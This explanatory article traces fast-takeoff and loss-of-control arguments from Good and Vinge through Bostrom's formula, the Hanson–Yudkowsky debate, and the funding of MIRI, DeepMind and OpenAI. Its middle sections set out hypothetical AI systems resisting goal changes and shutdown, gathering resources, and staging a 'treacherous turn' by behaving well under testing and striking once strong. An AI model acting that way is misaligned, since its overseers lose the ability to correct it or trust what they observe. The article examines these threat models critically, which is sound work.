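# Fast takeoff and loss of control: how the arguments entered technology policy and investment, and what their critics answered

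## The argument and its separate claims

In a takeoff, artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly matching people to far exceeding the best human performance in nearly every kind of intellectual work, a level called superintelligence. A takeoff is usually called fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or more. Policy documents use "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Mathematicians and philosophers have connected the two ideas since the 1950s.

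In its strongest form, the argument has four parts. AI systems that do AI research could make progress very fast. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable system need not care about people. Most goals, including ones that sound harmless, give a capable agent reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. If such a system became powerful enough, people might be unable to undo the mistake of building it. The conclusion is weaker than a prediction. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Gregor Betz, 2017) reconstructs the best-known version, which concludes that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that human extinction is a plausible default outcome of one.

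### Good, Vinge and the explosion

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the worry about loss of control to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM in which he described putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. He said the resulting "explosion" could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings."

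Later writers quote Good's 1965 version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes Good as adding that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

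*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. It did not, which counts against his forecast but not against his conditional claim that such a machine, if built, would lead to an intelligence explosion.

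In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea a name and predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, with the human era ending shortly afterwards. He argued that nobody could prevent this, because competition between people would drive it. He thought people could still choose the initial conditions, much as a small push decides where an avalanche begins.

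Here, recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is a run of self-improvement in which each gain makes the next come sooner. Usage varies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some authors require full automation of the research and others only a feedback loop. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for cases where capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

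Good's reasoning does not justify the word "unquestionably." If a machine can design a better machine, another improvement is possible, but it could take a week or a century, depending on how hard it is to find. Improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the two sides of that contest names. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort: when it is high, much work yields little gain. Then

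rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

This is true by definition, so it can't be used to forecast anything without assumptions about how the two quantities will change. Bostrom calls it "merely qualitative" as long as there are no units for intelligence and design effort. His argument for a fast takeoff rests on how he expects the numerator and denominator to change.

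The effort put into improving an AI system should grow once the system reaches human level, because it would attract money and researchers. Later the system might pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which it supplies most of that effort itself. From then on, any gain in its capability also adds to the effort, which Bostrom calls optimization power.

Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low just when the system reaches human level. A project could buy more computers and run more copies. A system that had just learned to read with understanding could take in the Library of Congress within weeks. If a single missing insight had been holding back an otherwise finished design, finding it could move the system from below human level to well above it.

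Bostrom then works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and the system does all the work on itself, so its capability grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. In the second, outside effort is constant and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's capability. Capability at first doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing hardware and software together. Once the system reaches the crossover and adds its own effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover, and the equation gives infinity at 18 months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, and Bostrom offers both cases only as illustrations. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one.

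*Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, challenges one reason for expecting low recalcitrance, that a human-level system would still have easy improvements available. If reading the internet or buying more hardware makes a system much smarter, its developers will probably have used both methods before it reaches human level. The history of language models supports the objection about reading, since they got their abilities by training on enormous amounts of text. The notes also list assumptions that the chapter needs but does not state, including that recalcitrance will not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence.

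The same notes show how weak a feedback loop can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement comes sooner by about that much. This loop is real but too weak to matter in practice. The loop could be much stronger for an AI system that does most of its developer's research, but in both cases the question is how large the effect is.

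### A worked example: the exponent φ

A stripped-down calculation shows what the quantity is. Let A stand for AI capability, starting from 1, and let it grow at the rate A to the power φ (the Greek letter phi):

dA/dt = A^φ

In Bostrom's terms, the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its capability A, and recalcitrance equals A^(1−φ). With φ = 1, recalcitrance is constant and A = e^t. With φ = 0.5, recalcitrance rises as the square root of capability, so each improvement is harder to find than the one before, and A = (1 + t/2)². With φ = 1.5, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the square root of capability, and A = 1/(1 − t/2)².

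| Time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the last row. With φ = 0.5, the first doubling takes 0.83 units of time, the second takes 1.17, and each later one takes longer still. With φ = 1, every doubling takes 0.69. With φ = 1.5, the first takes 0.59, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

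Economists would call φ an elasticity, because a one-percent rise in capability raises the speed of improvement by φ percent. Cunningham and colleagues find the same three regimes in their more elaborate models. When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as capability rises and the process fizzles out. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, so AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably" because an AI system could do all the work of AI research without causing an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough or some other input ran short.

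Much of the later dispute with economists is about this exponent, and the table shows why the dispute is hard to settle. At time 0.5 the highest of the three values is only 14% above the lowest, so anyone measuring capability with ordinary error at that stage could not tell which column described the world.

The exponent φ determines the shape of the curve, but the pace depends on the unit of time. If one unit is a month, capability still quadruples in two months at φ = 0.5, whereas if one unit is a decade, the curve takes twenty years to become vertical even at φ = 1.5. The exponent may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect that elasticities may fall as the loop runs into shortages of labor, computing power or data, in which case a period of acceleration would give way to more ordinary growth.

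### What counts as slow

Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories are hard to apply because nobody can say exactly when a takeoff begins or ends. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed an economic test instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval.

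An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in one year grows 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Bostrom might well have called it moderate, so people who say they expect a slow takeoff can mean very different things.

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff on the grounds that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have nearly as large an impact. Weaker systems should therefore transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. They would also improve themselves, but more slowly. He thought the best counterargument was the difference between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest change in brains led to an enormous change in power. He answered that AI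 developers select their systems for usefulness at every stage, whereas evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science.

AI Impacts, a research group, searched the historical record for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Such sudden jumps are therefore very rare but possible, though estimates of Stone Age output are weak evidence.

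Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement," objected to the test. He mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a system killed everyone within seconds, with no phase of extraordinary growth in between, so economic statistics would give no warning. He and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones would already have changed the world. Neither was certain, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their debate, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

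### Why intelligence does not fix goals

A system that became superintelligent in a week would be welcome if it shared people's goals, so the argument that a fast takeoff is dangerous also depends on a reason to doubt that it would share them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives one, called the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi without end.

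Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This is his answer to the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. An agent might have all of these skills and still lack the ability to recognize what is worth doing. Even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a superb planner might fail to grasp them. The thesis does not depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate, although that view would support it.

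This definition makes the thesis hard to refute, but it also means the thesis establishes rather little. It concerns which minds are possible, not the odds that a particular developer will produce a hostile or indifferent one. Bostrom is explicit that a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being easy to build. The step from "possible" to "likely" rests on a separate claim, that simple goals such as calculating pi are probably easier to install than anything resembling human values. A reader can accept orthogonality and still reject that step, for instance by expecting developers to get good at instilling the values they intend.

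### Why different goals lead to the same aims

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted." Without such countermeasures, by his argument, even an AI whose only goal was to calculate decimals of pi would not be safe.

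Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, not because they feel an urge to file one.

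An agent's incentive to keep its goals unchanged matters most for control. An agent whose goal is X will produce less X if it is given a different goal, so it has a reason to resist the change, even if its makers are the ones changing it and are right to do so. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as something with the same goal survives.

Giving an agent a modest goal does not obviously limit the resources it will use. Bostrom imagines an agent told to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check adds almost no certainty, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as it loses nothing by using resources and no other action has a higher expected value.

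The paperclip case also shows that the argument requires an agent that pursues a goal across an open-ended future and maximizes expected value, with negligible effort. Bostrom himself allows broad exceptions. Agents with rivals of similar power, or without easy means of expansion, may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence. An agent that wants others to trust it may even change its final goals to make its promises credible. The thesis is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious opposition, and whether one could arise depends largely on takeoff speed.

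### Why a mistake might be permanent

The control problem is how to keep a system more capable than its makers within the limits they set. Engineers usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again. In the preface to his book, Bostrom doubts that they could do so here: "we will only get one chance." He argues that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

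That claim depends on the earlier ones. Instrumental convergence would give a system a reason to resist, and much of its ability to do so would come from the speed of the takeoff. Bostrom observes that the leaders in past technology races of strategic importance were typically a few months to a few years ahead. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would therefore probably be over before the second-place project began its own. The leading project might then hold what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, and other powerful systems could check one that misbehaved.

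Another route to the same result does not require speed. Bostrom's book describes a future in which automated cars and weapons cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people conclude, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers test a much more capable system in an isolated environment, see it cooperate, and release it. Then comes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which a system that behaved well while weak, because that served its goals, strikes once it is strong. The turn can also happen without deception. A system with the goal of making its sponsor happy might please the sponsor in ordinary ways for years, until it becomes capable enough to find that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better.

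If this is right, a good safety record is weak evidence of safety, and the claim itself is hard to test by watching how systems behave, because a dangerous system waiting for an opportunity would look the same as a safe one. Evidence would have to come from other sources, such as an understanding of a system's internal workings, or experiments that give a weaker system a chance to misbehave and no clear sign that it is being tested.

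### Accepting one claim and rejecting the next

None of the four claims entails the one after it, and they point to different policies. The claim about speed makes waiting for warning signs look unsafe. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could pass several during a ten-year takeoff and none during a ten-week one. Bostrom writes of a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Only preparations already in place would help. Someone who expects a takeoff of many years can reasonably prefer to monitor the technology and deal with problems as they appear, unless they worry about the treacherous turn.

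Someone who accepts only the claim about speed, and expects machines to do as they are told, should worry about who owns the machines. That is a reason to try to win the race, invest in it, or negotiate limits with rivals, and none of these responses depends on machines having goals of their own.

Orthogonality supports spending on research into how to give systems the goals their makers intend, since an intelligent system may not be wise. Instrumental convergence supports testing systems for resistance to shutdown and limiting their access to money, computing power and their own code. Omohundro's qualification is consistent with these precautions, because a tendency that designers can counteract is an engineering problem, however difficult. Only the claim that mistakes may be permanent is a reason to depart from the usual approach to dangerous products, in which courts and regulators respond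 to harm after it occurs. It supports setting conditions that developers must meet before they train or release a system and, in the extreme case, a halt.

A person can accept the claims about an intelligence explosion and the need for control without favoring delay. Good argued for an explosion more confidently than almost anyone since, and he recognized that it would go well only if the machine stayed under control, but he concluded that it should be built soon.

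## 2000 to 2013: a small circle, an economist's objections and the first investors

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wrote in favor of bringing about superintelligence quickly. Born in 1979, he taught himself instead of attending high school. As a teenager he published an online essay, "Staring into the Singularity." Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* quotes its prediction that human civilization would end in less than thirty years. He meant this as good news, since he expected something better to replace it.

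In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." Yudkowsky later wrote that he had at first assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. He gave up that assumption in the early 2000s and came to the view that Bostrom would later call the orthogonality thesis. On that view, the builders would have to give such a mind good goals, and a careless builder who succeeded first could kill everyone.

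Yudkowsky still wanted to build a self-improving AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of his early forecasts, points out that the institute's website was asking for money to create one as late as 2006. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a more critical review, grew out of its author's impression that some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. That is a reason not to take his forecasts on trust, but it doesn't make his arguments any weaker.

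The institute reached people largely through its conferences. Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009, started the Singularity Summit, and under him the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. The investor Peter Thiel took part in the first summit, held at Stanford in May 2006. The San Francisco Chronicle called that summit a coming-out party for transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology. A writer in The New Atlantis described attending a 2009 panel where Thiel sat beside Yudkowsky and said that, once he learned of the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world." The writer found Yudkowsky condescending and Thiel charming.

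The institute was still small. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley, according to doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It sold its name and the summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013.

### Hanson's case against one project outrunning the world

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street. "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

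Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected an economy with machine intelligence to grow far faster than today's, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours, while Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in all of human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, so an investor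 would need persuading that UberTool had found another.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team built such tools, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson did not think a few more insights would have saved it. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

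Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest. Large differences in resources widen the gap, as do designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Information leaks narrow it because rivals copy whatever works, and shared standards make copying easier. Life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of competing forms, but the people who invented farming and industry did not take over everything. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

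Leaks do less to keep rivals close when capability grows faster. Suppose rivals copy each advance three months after the leader makes it. The leader is then 19% more capable than its rivals if capability doubles every year, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. So the argument from leaks is strong at ordinary rates of growth, but in a fast takeoff it holds only if copying speeds up too, which might happen if the rivals have capable AI of their own.

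### Apes, humans and reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added others. Of these, he cared most about "recursivity," the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought Engelbart's tools had too little of it, because a better mouse helps an engineer only slightly and leaves the engineer's brain, which does most of the engineering, unchanged. An AI that rewrote itself would be improving its equivalent of that brain.

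He also rejected Hanson's choice of precedents, saying that farming set too low a standard and that the arrival of human brains was a better comparison. Humans came to dominate species that had been around for millions of years longer. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thought most of the difference was in how they work. He argued that if a modest redesign by natural selection, which does not plan ahead, could do that much, an intelligent designer working on its own design might do far more.

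Hanson instead concluded from the same history that humans are powerful mainly because language has let them accumulate knowledge, probably for a million years. If some humans were given better brains and left in a forest, he expected everyone else to outcompete them. By analogy, a brilliant AI in a basement would lack most of what makes a civilization capable. Better brains and accumulated culture arrived together, so comparing humans with apes can't show which mattered more.

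In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put his side into economic terms. He asked what return an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence, that is, from using its mental labor to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, which would then supply more mental labor. Each round could bring more than the one before, or less. In the notation of the worked example above, he was asking whether φ is greater than 1.

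Yudkowsky drew evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. Brains use a lot of energy, so if they kept growing over millions of years, the benefit of a little extra brain must have continued to outweigh the energy it used. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the benefit was rising, presumably because better wiring made each addition more useful. He cautioned that this does not directly show how intelligence scales with brain size.

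The argument has two further gaps. The payoff in question is reproductive success, which may have come as much from winning social contests as from general problem-solving. And even if improvements did not become harder to find on the way from ape to human, they may become harder beyond that. Yudkowsky did not claim to have measured the return. He proposed that each side write down its return curves and say which ones were already inconsistent with history. Economists later took up this work with growth models.

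### How the predictions held up

Yudkowsky and Hanson were not mainly trying to forecast the next fifteen years, but both said a lot about how AI would be built. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews some 700 pages of their exchanges and considers, for each disagreement, whose readers would have been more surprised by what followed.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in millions of facts. Hanson admired its knowledge base and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky called most of it bogus, and today's leading systems don't need it. He also did better on brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running the copy on a computer. Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely to come first than AI written by programmers. Both gave wide ranges, so Yudkowsky gets only modest credit, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On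 AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that Hanson's position has become less relevant because emulation has not kept pace.

Hanson was right about whether AI projects could share improvements, which matters more to the dispute. Yudkowsky expected the projects to have such different designs that an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Even two AIs with the same design, he thought, would form their concepts separately and have thoughts "effectively written in a different language." Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a confusing variety and then converge. Most of the field has since converged on one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text. Engineers can also average the internal numbers of two models trained from a common starting point and get a working model.

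Hanson was also closer to right about computing power. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter most and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Hanson thought AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. AlexNet, the image-recognition program usually credited with starting the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded because graphics chips made it possible to train a much larger network. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky has since attributed this growth to the limits of the researchers. On that view, the small program exists but researchers haven't been able to find it, and spending more on chips can't disprove that.

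Other results are open to argument. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky cited it as evidence that accumulated human knowledge is no great barrier. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models, which are far more general, learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But they also have fairly simple designs and work across many subjects, and Yudkowsky maintains that this put reality even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own had been. The review found no clear statement of that prediction in the debate.

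The review concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. That seems fair as a judgment of their predictions about how people would build AI. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems do most of the research themselves, which was the subject of Yudkowsky's main claim, and the review was written before AI did much of that work. Hanson's successful predictions about sharing and computing power are also relevant to that stage, because both make it harder for a small project to get far ahead of everyone else unnoticed.

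### Thiel, Tallinn and the money for DeepMind

In his first comment on UberTool, Yudkowsky said he would distrust a company that talked to investors about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a project would not act that way. Within two years, a similar company was looking for money.

By then the institute had wealthy donors. According to *Thiel Foundation*, a page on the life-extension site Live Forever Club, Thiel offered $100,000 in matching funds in February 2006 and half of a $400,000 match in May 2007, and his foundation gave more than $1,627,000 in total. The site is a weak source, but Popular Science also reports a total of $1.6 million, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the foundation as a major donor.

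Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped found Skype, is the clearest case in these years of a rich man whose use of his money changed because of the written argument. He found "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007 and wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's essays in order, with each comment thread cut off where Yudkowsky stopped replying. After reading for most of a year, he wrote to Yudkowsky, and in 2009 they talked for four hours in a restaurant near San Francisco's airport. Tallinn then gave the institute $5,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors* now lists him at $1,631,447, including matching funds his gifts brought in.

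The link between the summits and DeepMind rests on an account by the biographer Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed the company's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, at length. Mallaby gave the account at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis had failed to interest London investors in an earlier company, so in 2010 he went to the summit in San Francisco and found Thiel. Knowing that Thiel was a strong chess player, Hassabis talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight and did not mention his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his pitch.

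Mallaby says that Thiel, whose venture firm is Founders Fund, invested $2 million for 50 percent of DeepMind, which valued the company at $4 million. Mallaby infers that Hassabis accepted such poor terms because nobody else was "crazy enough" to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. Any claim about Thiel's motives is also an inference. He had previously given money to prevent an AI disaster, but he could have had a venture capitalist's ordinary reasons for investing in a company that was building AI. His partners later lost patience and asked where the product was. According to Mallaby, Hassabis replied that this was the biggest invention in human history and asked whether they really wanted him to name a product.

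Tallinn has said that his fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the price Google eventually paid, 1% would have been worth about $6.6 million. The fund took no part in the first round, and Tallinn has corrected accounts that call him one of the original backers. He also became a director of DeepMind.

In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he said his aim was "to displace money that doesn't care." On the podcast Manifold, he said he also wanted a voice inside the companies and kept his investments small to avoid speeding them up. These aims conflict, since an investor with 1% displaces little money and has few votes. But he did not always keep his investments small. According to Semafor, he later led a $124 million round for the AI company Anthropic, and by 2023 he considered the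 strategy a failure.

### The sale to Google

By 2013 DeepMind needed more money and more computers than its investors would supply. In Mallaby's account, Google was the keenest bidder, and Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook partly to hurry Google along. Zuckerberg was thrilled about AI, but he was just as thrilled when Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3-D printing, so Hassabis decided he was not serious. Elon Musk also tried to buy the company, but Hassabis told Musk he lacked the computing power. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million ($658 million), and Mallaby says it went on to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on DeepMind's research.

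The safety conditions are harder to establish, because neither company has published the contract. Press reports at the time said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. Hassabis later confirmed this in interviews and said the terms also barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Reporting in 2019 described a stronger agreement, under which the board would control any human-level AI that DeepMind built. Google did not announce who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it met or what it could refuse.

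Such conditions could bind only Google. Tallinn said in 2026 that Hassabis's larger plan, for a while, was to build a comfortable lead over everyone else, then stop and use the time to make the technology safe. By Tallinn's account, the plan stopped working once OpenAI and other rivals appeared, because people and ideas moved between the companies and kept any one of them from getting far ahead.

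## 2014 to 2016: Bostrom's book, the founding of OpenAI and the first government reports

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It reached number 17 on the New York Times list of best-selling science books. Reviewers took it seriously but did not fully endorse it. The Economist's reviewer thought Bostrom had to devote much of the book to speculation built on "plausible conjecture," but still called the book valuable.

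The book owed its influence more to a few of its readers than to its sales. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates said in March 2015 that he would "highly recommend" it. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introductory text, collects the best-known warnings of the time. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that superintelligence "could spell the end of the human race," Gates put himself "in the camp that is concerned," and Musk spoke of "our greatest existential threat."

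Some of this concern was older than the book. Hawking and three other scientists had published a warning a few months before it came out. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), later quoted their view that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever." Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind before the book went on sale. The book gave people who were already worried a long and careful statement of the case that they could recommend to others.

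In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had helped found, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. It also published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial." Thousands of people signed, including Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind and many academic researchers. The letter did not call for a pause or regulation, or mention superintelligence. Researchers could sign it without accepting any of Bostrom's claims, so the signatures are poor evidence that the field agreed with him.

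Musk then gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million. The gift would have paid for both for five years.

### An investor's version of the argument

In early 2015 Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator (YC), which invests in very young companies, published two blog posts about superintelligence, which he called superhuman machine intelligence. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, says that developing superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but unlikely to kill everyone. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

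Altman's post contains most of the argument from Bostrom's book, including instrumental convergence. He compared a machine that wiped people out in pursuit of some other goal to people washing their hands, who kill bacteria without wishing them ill. He added that, when he was a student in Stanford's AI lab, programs often reached their goals in ways nobody had predicted.

Altman was less precise than Bostrom about speed. He described progress as a "double exponential" that might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical." In the worked example above, a double exponential such as A = e^(e^t) grows faster than the φ = 1 case but eventually slower than any case with φ above 1. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the doubling times do not add up to a finite total, so the curve becomes extremely steep without ever becoming vertical. Altman gave no measurements to support his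 description. He also acknowledged that progress might be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

In the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on all governments to regulate the development of superintelligence and said the United States would need a new agency to do it. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond some checkpoint, developers would have to work on computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He was not optimistic that such rules would stop anything except accidents.

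Altman also wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys," because what happened with the first superintelligence would matter so much. A reader could conclude from this that the good guys should get started. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

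### "Someone other than Google"

Less than three months later, on May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and that the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation." Their correspondence became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents it in order.

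By June 24 Altman had proposed that the laboratory try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment," which he called the distributed version of the future and thought the safest. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. Five people would decide how to use the technology when the right course was not obvious: Altman, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman had also been planning a public letter on regulation, but he now suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

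In November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. He and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) says that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If those figures are close to the totals, the nonprofit received about a seventh of the announced sum.

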